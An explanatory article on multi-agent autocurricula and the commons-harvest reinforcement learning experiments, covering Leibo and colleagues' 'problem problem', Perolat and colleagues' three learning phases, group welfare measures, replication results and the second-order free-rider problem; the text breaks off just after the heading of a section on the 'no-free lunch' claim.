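# Multi-agent autocurricula and the feedback between learning agents and shared resources

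## What is an autocurriculum, and what problem is it meant to solve?

An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that learning agents create for one another as each adapts to the rest. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind coined the term in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), but the idea also applies outside software. For example, when predators evolve to run faster, their prey must adapt to escape, which in turn makes hunting harder for the predators. Researchers hope that several learners sharing an environment might keep acquiring skills for much longer than a lone learner would, without anyone having to design the challenges.

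### Learning alone and learning together

Most work on autocurricula uses reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. At each step, the agent observes its surroundings, acts and receives a number as its reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it observes into an action. Its return is the total reward it collects in one episode (one run of the task from start to finish), though many algorithms give later rewards less weight. Training shifts the policy toward actions that have raised the return.

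Learning agents face a persistent problem in balancing exploitation (doing what has worked best so far) with exploration (trying something that may turn out better or worse). An agent that only exploits tends to get stuck at a local optimum, a policy that beats all its close variants even though a very different policy would get far more reward.

When several agents act in one world, the usual model is a Markov game. The next state of the world depends on the current state and on everybody's actions at once, and each agent receives its own reward. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, define the return that each player can expect. For the first of two players, written out step by step, it is

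$$V_1(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots\right]$$

Here $R_0$, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the first player's rewards at successive steps, each of which can depend on what both players do. The factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over chance. The first player's expected return depends on both its own policy, $\pi_1$, and the other player's policy, $\pi_2$, but the first player controls only $\pi_1$. So when the other player learns, the expected return from a given $\pi_1$ can change even though the rules of the game have not. In the 2017 experiments, each agent treated its rival as part of the environment, so the environment appeared to keep changing as the rival learned.

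A curriculum is a sequence of tasks, often running from easy to hard, that leads a learner to behaviour it would be unlikely to reach by starting with the hardest task. A researcher normally designs the sequence. Self-play, which means training an agent against current or earlier copies of itself, supplies one automatically because the opponent is always about as good as the learner. Even an untrained agent therefore wins some games. Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2019), in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an untrained program facing a grandmaster never wins, so it never receives a reward and has nothing to learn from.

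### The problem problem

Leibo and colleagues begin their argument for autocurricula by imagining a one-player version of Go, in which the player places black stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with 72 stones, and a learner that finds it has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, white's walls block black's expansion and black has to respond. The result is Go, which people have played for millennia.

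The example makes the thesis look a little stronger than it is. Noughts and crosses also has two players, yet a child can master it in an afternoon, while some pursuits that need only one person, such as mathematics, show no sign of running out of challenges. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge the first point. In games with few possible strategies, they expect play to approach a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, and new challenges to stop appearing. How much difficulty a second player adds therefore depends on how much the rules allow.

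Leibo and colleagues were mainly criticizing how AI researchers worked. If intelligence is the ability to adapt to many complex environments, then the environments an agent trains in limit how intelligent it can become. By 2019 laboratories had built rich three-dimensional worlds in which agents navigated mazes, foraged over rough terrain and took visual search tests borrowed from psychology. To raise the limit, researchers had to build more worlds, and building one takes about as much work as designing a video game. Leibo and colleagues call this the "problem problem", the engineering problem of generating large numbers of interesting environments for learning.

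Creating tasks is still a bottleneck, and there are now estimates of what it costs. In early 2026, Barber and Denain, writing in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, gathered answers from 18 people at AI laboratories and at the startups that sell them training environments. Most quoted between $200 and $2,000 for a single task. A replica of a website cost around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Tasks also stop being useful, much as solitary Go does, because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. One interviewee would consider dropping a task once the model passes it about 70 per cent of the time.

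Developers may still be able to build more environments by hand. The same article mentions a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, which is little compared with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. The difficulty interviewees described was maintaining quality while making more tasks, which takes skilled people and constant checking. More tasks may not be enough, though. According to *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), they mainly strengthen competence under one set of rules, and an agent that must cope with changing rules needs environments whose rules differ.

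Leibo and colleagues ask how evolution produced innovations without engineers. Their answer is that each species' innovations become part of the environment to which other species must adapt. For instance, early photosynthesizers produced most of the oxygen in the atmosphere, which many later organisms came to depend on. Agents that share a resource can challenge each other in the same way, because those that learn to harvest it faster leave less for the rest. Leibo and colleagues call anything that evolves or learns an "adaptive unit", whether it is a species, a software agent or a society.

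### Which strategy, and how to carry it out

Agents can set one another lessons of this kind only if two conditions hold. The first is that carrying out a strategy must itself take learning. In a textbook game a player simply chooses "cooperate" or "defect", but in a Markov game it has to carry out either strategy through a series of smaller actions. In Gathering, one of the games from 2017, two agents collect apples on a grid. Each has eight actions: four steps, two rotations, standing still, and firing a beam that temporarily removes the rival if it hits twice. To defect, an agent must play aggressively over an episode of 1,000 steps, which involves finding its rival, lining up the shots and then getting back to the apples. Leibo and colleagues treat cooperativeness as a property of whole policies rather than single actions, and as a matter of degree.

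They also had evidence that this is more than a point about terminology. They reduced Gathering to a two-by-two payoff table, and did the same for Wolfpack, a game in which two agents hunt prey. Both tables were Prisoner's Dilemmas, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither defected. But a change to the experiment that encouraged cooperation in one game discouraged it in the other. An analysis of the tables alone could not have predicted this, because they had the same structure.

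The other requirement is that a player's best strategy must change when other players change theirs. Suppose two players can each follow strategy A or B. The table below shows only the column player's payoffs. The numbers are invented; Leibo and colleagues use letters in their version.

| | Column player carries out A | Column player carries out B |
|---|---|---|
| Row player follows A | 2 | 2 |
| Row player follows B | 1 | 4 |

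As long as the row player follows strategy A, the column player earns 2 whatever it does, so its reward landscape is flat. Strategy B may take a long series of well-timed moves, and a learner guided by its rewards has no reason to learn them. When the row player switches to B, the column player earns 1 from A and 4 from B. The map and the rules haven't changed, but the landscape now slopes toward B, so the column player's rewards give it a reason to learn B.

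The paper calls such a change a challenge, meaning a change in how well a unit's possible policies do relative to one another. If the row player's switch had instead cut both of the column player's payoffs from 2 to 1, the column player would have been worse off but would not have faced a challenge, because its two strategies would still have had equal payoffs. A challenge can also be beneficial. For example, animals that drift to an uninhabited island may find that ways of foraging that competition ruled out on the mainland now work.

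Once the column player has mastered B, the row player's payoffs may shift too. The row player then learns a new response, which shifts the column player's landscape again. A curriculum here is a sequence of challenges, and an autocurriculum is one that the adaptive units generate themselves. On this account, innovation happens when one of these shifts pushes a learner off a local optimum where it would otherwise have stayed for good.

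The table shows an incentive but not how an agent could learn to act on it. A column player that has half learned B might earn less than one that sticks to A, in which case following the reward would not lead it to B. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar difficulty. If a useful behaviour is complex enough, an agent may take so long to produce it by chance that rewards cannot guide its learning. The paper argues that rivals in an arms race improve together, so most encounters are between agents of similar ability and the next improvement stays within reach. This is plausible when an ability can improve by degrees, as speed does in cheetahs and gazelles, but less obvious for a skill that brings no reward until it is complete.

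Challenges also differ in their source. An exogenous challenge comes from competition with other units at the same level, such as when a rival changes its strategy. An endogenous challenge comes from conflict or poor coordination among the members of a group, when the group itself is treated as the adaptive unit. Leibo and colleagues give the example of cancer, in which some of the body's cells stop cooperating and serve their own short-term growth. The label depends on the level of analysis. If one fisher takes too much, the neighbouring fisher faces an exogenous challenge and the village an endogenous one. A unit without parts can face only exogenous challenges. Groups may respond with an institution, a system of rules, norms or beliefs that changes what members gain from their actions, but maintaining the institution can become the next dilemma.

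### Exploration by exploitation

When the rewards for different behaviors shift, an agent can discover new behaviors just by following its current estimate of what earns the most reward. As its old policy loses value, the estimate changes and the agent switches to a different policy. Leibo and colleagues call this exploration by exploitation.

Reinforcement learning methods more often add exploration deliberately. The simplest way is to make some actions random. The agents in Gathering began by acting entirely at random, and the share of random actions then fell steadily to one in ten. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) describes more elaborate methods that give the agent an extra reward for reaching states it has rarely visited or predicts badly. The bonus fades as those states become familiar, and the agent returns to its original task.

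Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues see two problems with curiosity. Computation used to seek new goals can't be used to get better at existing ones, and even if a designer avoids that trade-off, someone must still decide in which direction the agent should explore. Competition with a rival provides that direction, because the new behaviors that succeed are those that work against what the rival is currently doing.

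Leibo and colleagues add an argument from human history. By about 14,500 years ago, people had spread from Africa into nearly every habitat on land, learning to find water in the Australian desert and to hunt seals under Arctic ice. The researchers see considerable evidence that climate change and growing populations drove this spread, and none that curiosity did. The lack of evidence for curiosity is a weak argument against it, because it is hard to say what trace curiosity would have left. But the evidence for climate change and population growth does show that outside pressure can produce a great deal of exploration.

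In software, the two approaches have mostly been combined. The Gathering agents always took some random actions, and the agents in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* trained with a term that favours varied behaviour, so neither experiment can show that shifting incentives are enough on their own.

The 2019 paper could not show it either, because it is a self-described manifesto that sets out a research programme and reports no new experiments. Its support comes from earlier systems, such as the Go program AlphaGo, and from biology and human history. Leibo and colleagues also concede the main weakness, which is that in a game like rock-paper-scissors every change of strategy brings back an old problem, so the agents may learn and unlearn the same things forever. They answer "Perhaps not" to the question of whether autocurricula will produce enough variety to solve the problem problem, and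 they look to humans' long cultural memory for a way out of the cycle. Five years later, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, including Leibo, wrote that multi-agent algorithms were still failing at "compounding innovation", in which new behaviour keeps building on earlier new behaviour.

### A second meaning of the word

"Autocurriculum" has since acquired another meaning, in which a teacher algorithm picks or builds training tasks for a student agent. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced an influential version, unsupervised environment design. A developer supplies an environment with some settings left open, such as the positions of a maze's walls, and the algorithm fills them in. In the paper's method, one agent builds the level and two others, a protagonist and an antagonist, attempt it. The builder's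 reward is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. The builder gets no reward for an impossible level, because both agents fail, so it gets the most reward from levels that are solvable but still too hard for the protagonist.

The newer usage can mislead even in a title. In *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026), a model that interprets video watches a team of agents play the strategy game StarCraft and recommends the next scenario to train on. The curriculum therefore comes from the model, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. After further training on three scenarios that no curriculum had included, these teams won 53, 84 and 76 per cent of their matches, compared with 49, 0 and 59 per cent for teams first trained on randomly chosen scenarios.

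Some uses of the term "autocurriculum" involve only one agent. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a language model whose mistakes determine which problems it trains on next.

*MAESTRO* (Samvelyan et al., 2023) distinguishes curricula that vary the parameters of the environment from those that vary the policies of the co-players. Its own method varies both, so the two meanings can overlap, but they leave the designer with different work. With a teacher algorithm, the designer has to specify a space of possible tasks and a measure of which task is worth setting next. In the 2019 sense, each agent pursues its own reward and the curriculum is a by-product. The designer doesn't have to choose the tasks, but nothing in the process favours the skills the designer was hoping for.

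## How does learning to harvest a shared resource change the task for everyone?

A shared resource is one of the simplest settings in which learning agents can create challenges for one another. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, the starting point for most later work, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put a group of learning agents in an orchard where apples grow back only near other apples. As the agents became better at picking, they collected fewer apples, and their harvest recovered only after they learned to knock one another out of the game. Later researchers have reproduced the decline many times, but the recovery much less reliably.

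### Why economists expect overuse

A common-pool resource, such as a fishery, a pasture or a groundwater basin, is hard to keep people from using, and whatever one user takes is unavailable to the others. If it is renewable, it has a stock (the fish in the sea) and a flow (the new fish that appear each year), and the flow depends on the stock. Users can take the flow indefinitely, but if they take more, the stock shrinks and later flows shrink with it.

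The economist Scott Gordon came to the problem through fieldwork. Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024), in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, describe the survey of Prince Edward Island's fishing industry that he carried out for a Canadian government board in 1951. The number of traps and fishermen had grown substantially, but landings had not risen in years. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, set out a theory of why this happens, which included a small model:

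$$P = a - bL, \qquad L = cEP, \qquad C = qE$$

The catch $L$ depends on fishing effort $E$ (boats, traps and hours) and the fish population $P$. The constant $a$ is the population without fishing, $b$ is how much each unit of catch reduces it, and $c$ is how effective the effort is. Each unit of effort costs $q$, so the total cost is $C = qE$. The profit is $L - C$, with the catch valued in the same units as the cost.

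A sole owner would add effort only while each extra unit brought in more than it cost. In an open fishery, newcomers respond to the average boat's earnings and keep arriving until those earnings only just cover its costs. The table shows this for an invented case in which the first boat on an unfished ground would catch fish worth four times its running costs ($ca = 4q$).

| | Sole owner | Open fishery |
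|---|---|---|
| Effort | 1 | 3 |
| Catch | 2 | 3 |
| Cost | 1 | 3 |
| Profit | 1 | 0 |
| Fish population, compared with no fishing | one half | one quarter |

The open fishery uses three times the effort for one and a half times the catch, and nobody makes a profit. In Gordon's words, the sea's resources "yield no economic rent", meaning no surplus after costs. His model gives the point at which a fishery settles but has no equation for how fish multiply over time. According to Parent and colleagues, the biologist Milner Schaefer added one three years later.

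Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, made a similar argument about a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds but shares the damage from overgrazing with all the other herdsmen. So each keeps adding animals until they ruin the pasture. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out that Hardin acknowledged William Lloyd, who had made the same point in lectures in the 1830s, but did not mention Gordon. Hardin's remedies were private property, or something like it, and "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and fines.

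The strongest form of the argument is that a user who holds back never gains from it and still suffers from what everyone else takes, so even someone who sees the ruin coming cannot prevent it alone. But overuse does not always deplete a resource completely, even in theory. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) analyses several populations whose leaders each decide how hard to exploit a common resource. At equilibrium, the resource declines as the number of populations grows, but under some conditions it never runs out.

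The political scientist Elinor Ostrom challenged the prediction by documenting communities that had kept their fisheries, pastures or irrigation systems going without a private owner or a government to force them. Leibo and colleagues stress how much work this took. In several of her cases, people set up complex and fairly demanding arrangements so that the group would accept punishments as legitimate and nobody had to bear the burden of punishing alone. Unlike Hardin's herdsmen, who each decide separately, the people Ostrom studied could bargain and agree on rules.

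The agents of Perolat and colleagues cannot do any of that, because they have no language and no officials to appeal to. The experiment therefore tests whether a group can escape the tragedy of the commons through trial and error alone, a possibility that both Hardin's argument and Ostrom's leave open.

### The commons game

The game is played on a grid where some squares can hold an apple. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it picks. It sees only 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and has the same eight actions as in Gathering, including firing a beam. An agent hit by the beam is out of the game for 25 steps. The hit itself doesn't change either agent's reward, but the victim can't pick apples during those steps, and the shooter spends time chasing and aiming.

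Each agent learns by Q-learning. Its neural network estimates $Q(o, a)$, the total discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ on seeing $o$. After each step, training moves the estimate toward

$$r + \gamma \max_b Q(o', b)$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action $b$ in the new situation $o'$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and otherwise acts at random. The learners are independent, meaning that each has its own network and learns only from its own observations and rewards.

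The regrowth rule creates the dilemma. On every step, an empty site has a chance of producing an apple that depends on how many apples are growing within two squares of it. If that number stays the same, the average wait in steps is one divided by that chance.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| More than 4 | 0.1 | 10 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
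| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| None | 0 | Never |

Once agents have stripped an area, it stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps and the map resets.

A small invented example shows why the number of harvesters matters. In an isolated block of four sites, all within two squares of one another, a harvester that always leaves three apples standing has one empty site, which yields 0.05 apples per step on average. If it leaves only two, the two empty sites each have only a 0.01 chance of regrowing an apple per step, so together they yield 0.02. Picking the third apple therefore brings in one apple now but reduces the average yield by 0.03 apples on every later step.

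With a discount factor of 0.99, a steady stream of reward is worth about 100 times its amount per step, so the loss comes to about three apples. A lone harvester bears all of it and does better to wait. If twelve agents share the block's future apples equally, each loses a quarter of an apple, while the one that picks gains a whole apple. With three harvesters, an agent that picks the third apple gains about as much as it loses, and with four or more it gains more than it loses. An agent has even less reason to wait if a rival is likely to take the apple anyway, since the stock then shrinks either way.

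Experiments support both claims. On a small map that even a randomly moving agent would sometimes strip bare, a lone learner improved steadily and came close to the best possible policy. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) varied the number of harvesters in a related game, Commons Harvest, from one to seven. The total harvest was highest with a single agent. It was sustained with two to four agents in all five repetitions, but collapsed with five to seven. Several agents could in principle do at least as well as one, so the map did not cause the collapse. Willis and colleagues attribute it to the incentive Hardin described, in which the agent that picks an apple gets all the benefit while everyone shares the harm from slower regrowth.

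### How to measure a group

A single agent's return says little about the state of the group, so Perolat and colleagues defined four measures. For $N$ agents in an episode of $T$ steps, where agent $i$ has return $R^i$, they are

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_i R^i}{T}\right], \qquad E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R^i - R^j|}{2N \sum_i R^i}$$

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_i t^i\right], \qquad P = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[NT - \sum_i \sum_t I(o^i_t)\right]}{T}$$

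Efficiency, $U$, is the number of apples the whole group collects per step. Equality, $E$, is 1 when all agents collect the same amount. If two agents collect 30 and 10 apples, $E$ is 0.75.

Sustainability, $S$, is the average time at which agents collect their apples, where $t^i$ is that average for agent $i$. A group that harvests evenly through a 1,000-step episode scores about 500. A group that harvests evenly but uses up the apples in the first 200 steps scores about 100, even if it collects just as many. Peace, $P$, is the average number of agents not in a time-out, where $I$ equals 1 while an agent is in a time-out and 0 otherwise.

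### Three phases of learning

Perolat and colleagues describe three phases of training on a large open map. A single agent could not deplete the resource on this map, but several harvesting at once could fairly easily.

The first phase, called naivety, lasts until about episode 900. The agents start by moving at random and picking whatever apples they come across. The trees stay full, and efficiency is already close to its peak. As the agents learn, they head for the densest patches. They find no benefit in the beam and soon stop using it, so peace rises. Sustainability is already falling, though, because they collect their apples earlier and earlier in the episode.

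The tragedy phase begins after about episode 900. Every agent now harvests as fast as it can, so the apples have no time to grow back. At the height of this phase, the orchard is bare by about step 500 and stays bare for the rest of the episode. At the lowest point, the group collects less than half as many apples as it did when its members moved at random.

The agents had become more skilled, although in ordinary reinforcement learning a fall like this would suggest that training had gone wrong. Moving quickly to a dense patch earns an agent more than wandering, whatever the others are doing. But the size of the harvest also depends on the stock, which depends on how fast all the agents pick. One agent's improvement did little damage while the others were unskilled, but once they had all improved in the same way, they picked faster than the orchard could regrow.

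The third phase, maturity, begins at about episode 1,500. The agents discover that when apples are very scarce, knocking out a rival with the beam saves the apples that rival would have taken. They then gradually learn to use the beam when apples are less scarce too. Peace declines steadily, while efficiency and sustainability climb back to slightly above their original levels. In a typical late episode, the apples last to the end.

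Conflict helps because it removes harvesters. An agent that is hit can't pick for 25 steps. If a group of twelve landed six hits on different agents every 25 steps, half of its members would be out of play at any time. The remaining agents can pick as greedily as before without exhausting the trees. Perolat and colleagues explain in ecological terms that the fighting reduces the effective population to below what the environment can support.

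Perolat and colleagues also trained agents that could not use the beam. Sustainability ended considerably lower, and the agents often exhausted the apples before the episode was over. This is the best evidence that the beam caused the recovery, and it also means the agents had not learned to hold back. They conclude that trial-and-error learning may be a powerful way to promote sustainable use. That is true of the outcome in this game, but the agents achieved it by suppressing one another, which worked only because the designers had supplied a weapon whose harm lasts no more than 25 steps.

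### Territories and unequal shares

An agent that could keep all others out of part of the orchard would, like a lone harvester, gain by looking after its trees. To see whether an agent could learn this, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent drove the others out of a territory and kept a healthy stock of apples inside it, while the other eleven usually exhausted the rest of the map. Across repeated runs, the agent with the beam moved around a smaller area than the others and collected more apples.

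This looks like Hardin's private property, except that no authority granted it. People sometimes arrive at a similar arrangement. Lobster fishers have divided up their fishing grounds, and volunteers who shared a resource in a laboratory video game often divided it into territories.

When all twelve agents have the beam, walls can provide the advantage instead. Perolat and colleagues compared four maps with separate regions of apples. On two of them, walls enclosed each region except for a single entrance. On one of these, the apples in one region were closer together and so grew back faster. The third map had two more entrances to each region, and the fourth had no walls. The easier it was to keep others out, the more unequal the returns became. On the single-entrance maps, the first agent to learn how to guard a region took the largest share of the apples for a long time. Its lead eventually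 faded when the regions were equally productive, but the other agents never caught up when one region was richer. On the two more open maps, the first agent to learn gained no lasting advantage.

Exclusion therefore protected the resource mostly for the armed agent, whose territory stayed productive. The eleven agents outside it still shared a commons, which was now smaller.

### Reading a Schelling diagram

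To test whether the agents fight more than is good for them, Perolat and colleagues used a chart devised by the economist Thomas Schelling, which reduces a game with many players to a choice between two policies. Here, one learned policy tags other players with the beam and the other does not. The horizontal axis shows the number of players who do not tag, and three curves show the average return of the taggers, the non-taggers and the whole group. The researchers plotted the points from simulated games with different mixes of the two policies.

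If the taggers' curve is higher at every mix, each player does better by tagging whatever the others do, so the Nash equilibrium is for everyone to tag. The group's curve peaks at the mix that is best for the group as a whole. The slopes show how one player's switch affects the rest.

After 3,000 episodes, an agent got more reward by tagging, however many of the others tagged, but the group did best with seven non-taggers. The agents had escaped one social dilemma and entered another, in which the group would do better if more of them stopped tagging.

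The effect of adding a non-tagger also changed over training. After 500 episodes, each additional non-tagger lowered everybody's returns. After 3,000 episodes, once there were more than five non-taggers, adding another lowered the returns of the other non-taggers but raised those of the remaining taggers. A likely reason is that non-taggers compete with their neighbours for apples but are easy for taggers to push aside. These charts pair policies from the same stage of training, so they cannot separate the effects of better aim and scarcer apples.

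*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) draws similar diagrams for Commons Harvest, but with a choice between restraint and greed. The cooperators came from groups in which all agents shared one reward, and the defectors from groups in which each agent kept its own. On the open map, a single defector severely cut the other players' returns. Defectors usually take the last apple in a patch, which kills the patch for good, and cooperators tend to pick less when a defector is around. On a map with two walled rooms, it took more than one defector to do such damage. A lone defector that had emptied one room still had to find the entrance to the other.

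*OpenSocialJax* (2026) later applied the method to language models. Each copy of a model received a prompt describing it as either self-interested or caring about the whole group, and both games tested were social dilemmas. Because the prompts assigned these roles, the diagrams show the payoffs from each role but not which one an agent would learn to adopt. The 2017 diagrams at least used policies that agents had learned.

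### Does the recovery replicate?

Several groups have trained agents on versions of this game, usually as a baseline for testing a remedy. The tragedy of the commons appears in nearly all of these experiments.

Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, reproduced both the collapse and the gradual recovery with deep Q-learning, the method used in 2017, although they report only one run. When they switched to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is now more common, the agents over-harvested and never recovered, even with prolonged training and a range of settings.

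Caftory and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the data each algorithm trains on. PPO learns only from its current policy's recent experience. Once all the agents are greedy, that experience comes almost entirely from stripped orchards, so they have little from which to learn any other behavior. Deep Q-learning normally also trains on stored older experience, so it may still draw on episodes from before the collapse.

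Stored experience cannot be enough to produce the recovery, however. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) trained ten agents with standard deep Q-learning in ten independent runs. Average returns peaked at about 67 early in training, then fell to roughly 50 and stayed low. Sustainability fell steadily from about 480 to 260. These agents had a time-out beam and were less peaceful than groups to which Wu had added a reputation system. They were evidently hitting one another, but this did not bring the apples back. Wu's version differs in several details; for example, apples cannot regrow on a square where an agent is standing. The recovery may therefore depend on how much harvesting time a hit removes and how quickly apples regrow.

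In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), both comparison methods also rose to a peak in the Harvest game and then settled at a much lower level. Guo and colleagues measured how much a group can lose this way. With PPO on the open map, agents that each kept their own reward averaged a return of 67, compared with 420 for agents that shared a reward. The selfish groups left about one apple on the map, and the sharing groups left about 24.

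Selfish agents also did poorly on a map with two walled rooms that a player could defend, scoring 71 compared with 338 for agents with a shared reward. This is hard to reconcile with the territories reported in 2017. One possible reason is that the agents in Guo and colleagues' published training curves all used the same network, which may make it harder for one agent to take ownership of a room while the rest do not.

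*A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management* (Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues, 2020) studies the same dilemma in a simulated water plant, where four learning controllers each supply a different sector through a valve. The plant starts with 0.5 units of water and loses 0.1 units per step when all four valves are open, so without replenishment it would run dry in five steps. The study compared seven learning methods that gave the controllers different amounts of information about one another. Most of the resulting systems were still inefficient at equilibrium. One system, in which neighbouring controllers exchanged learned messages and each had a stake in its neighbours' rewards, reached an equilibrium where cooperation was best for every controller. Unlike in the commons game, a low stock does not slow replenishment, because the water refills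 at a constant rate.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained on collective rewards and tested in a fishing game that stated the sustainable quota. At every stage of training that the researchers tested, the fishers asked for between 1.00 and 1.06 times the quota, and the stock never collapsed. The Q-learners, by contrast, have to discover from their own harvests that such a limit exists, and they may have depleted the patch by the time the evidence is clear.

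The collapse occurs consistently across learning methods and versions of the game, but the evidence for the recovery comes only from the 2017 experiment and one later run.

### From policy to stock and back

Every episode of the commons game has the same rules and starts with the same full orchard. But the orchard's usual condition a few hundred steps later depends on every agent's policy, so it changes during training.

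In the early episodes, the agents pick apples slowly enough that the trees stay full, so finding dense patches is worthwhile and firing the beam wastes time. Once the agents learn to find dense patches, the orchard begins to run out partway through the episode. Rivals might then take the remaining apples, which may never grow back, so it becomes worthwhile to remove rivals by tagging them with the beam. As the agents learn to tag, the apples last longer and the incentives shift again.

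The agents kept tagging once apples were plentiful, and did so more readily than when apples were scarce. The run without the beam suggests that the orchard stays full only while something limits harvesting, which would explain why the recovery needed tagging.

The agents' own learning made tagging, which had been useless, profitable compared with peaceful picking. That change counts as a challenge, though the fall in returns alone would not. The agents responded with behaviour they had earlier abandoned, and it lifted their returns out of a deep slump. In these respects the experiment is a clear example of an autocurriculum as Leibo and colleagues later described it.

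This is weaker evidence for exploration by exploitation, the idea that shifting rewards are enough to lead agents to new behaviour. At the end of training, the agents still chose one in ten of their actions at random from eight options. At that rate, an agent fires the beam by accident about a dozen times in 1,000 steps. Each agent therefore kept seeing what the beam could do, and might not have rediscovered this without the random actions.

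The agents learn to harvest and then to fight over the harvest, but the sequence does not escalate much further. Perolat and colleagues describe maturity as continuing indefinitely and report no fourth phase in which successful tagging creates a new problem, such as dodging the beam or forming alliances. The agents also never return to peaceful wandering. One reason their behavior settles is that the late Schelling diagram has an all-tagging equilibrium, in which no agent gains by going back to peace.

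Leibo and colleagues see hints of an emerging institution in this and similar experiments. That seems generous for the commons game, because the agents gain from removing any competitor, even one that harvests with care, while the institutions Ostrom studied punish people who take too much. Rules and sanctions could create further problems, such as who will take on the burden of enforcing them, but nothing in the 2017 results shows the agents facing such problems.

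The game's design also limits how long the sequence can run. The number of agents is fixed, so when the orchard recovers, no newcomers arrive to harvest the surplus, unlike in Gordon's fishery. If the recovery attracted more harvesters, the pressure on the stock could return.

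## Can cooperation create its own sequence of challenges?

Leibo and colleagues argue that cooperation can create its own sequence of challenges, because solving one social dilemma tends to open another. A social dilemma is a situation in which each member of a group gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does. A rule against overfishing, for example, does nothing unless somebody enforces it, and each fisher would rather leave that work to the others. If every solution has a similar flaw, a group could face a long series of endogenous challenges without any outside rival. The agents in the 2017 commons game never faced this second dilemma, because they had no rules to enforce. Agents in later experiments have learned to punish, but the designers built in the motive for punishing. If the argument is right, a group should struggle to supply that motive itself.

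### Who pays for enforcement?

Suppose five people fish the same lake. Each week, any of them can take extra fish, which gives that person a benefit of 1 but does 1.5 of damage, shared equally among all five. Someone who takes extra fish gains 1 and loses only 0.3 from the damage they cause, so they are better off doing it whatever the others do. But if all five do it, each gains 1 and loses 1.5, leaving everyone 0.5 worse off than if nobody had.

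The group could agree on a fine of 1 for taking extra fish. The fine turns a net gain of 0.7 into a net loss of 0.3, but only in weeks when somebody stands guard. Each guarded week saves every member 0.5, or 2.5 across the group, but the guard loses 1 by guarding and gets back only 0.5. The table shows what one member earns over a five-week season, compared with a season in which nobody guards.

| Other members who each guard a week | This member never guards | This member also guards a week |
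|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |

In every row the member does better by not guarding. If all five reason this way, nobody guards and they all get 0, although they would get 1.5 each by taking turns. This is the second-order free-rider problem, which Robert Axelrod, Toshio Yamagishi and Douglas Heckathorn analysed in the 1980s. Courts and police forces are familiar cases. As Hilbe (2014) points out, they are costly to maintain, and people can exploit them just as they exploit the public good they protect. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes how cooperators who never punish should do better than those who do and gradually displace them, until too few punishers remain to keep free riders in check.

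The fishers could also fine anyone who skips guard duty. Social scientists call a rule about enforcing other rules a metanorm, and according to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, metanorms vary substantially across societies. Leibo and colleagues cite evidence that people in societies without a state disapprove of those who leave the punishing to others. But somebody has to check the duty roster and collect the second fine, and each member would again prefer that someone else do it. Following Ostrom, Leibo and colleagues suggest that institutions at each level can create a further dilemma at the level above.

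In the lake example, though, the series may end almost at once. Suppose that checking the roster lowers the checker's payoff by 0.2 a season and is enough to make everyone guard. The arrangement is worth 1.5 to each member, so a member who does all the checking alone still gains 1.3. Each would rather someone else did it, but none would let the arrangement collapse to avoid it. Game theorists call this a game of chicken. Heckathorn (1996), in *The Dynamics and Dilemmas*, shows that a collective action problem can become a game of chicken. It can also become an assurance game, in which cooperating is each person's best choice as long as the others cooperate too. In both games, the members may still argue or lose trust in one another, but they are no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

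### Is there really no free lunch?

Leibo and colleagues say that social dilemmas have a "no-free lunch" property, meaning that once a group resolves one, another appears elsewhere. They consider three kinds of model in which groups seem to escape this.

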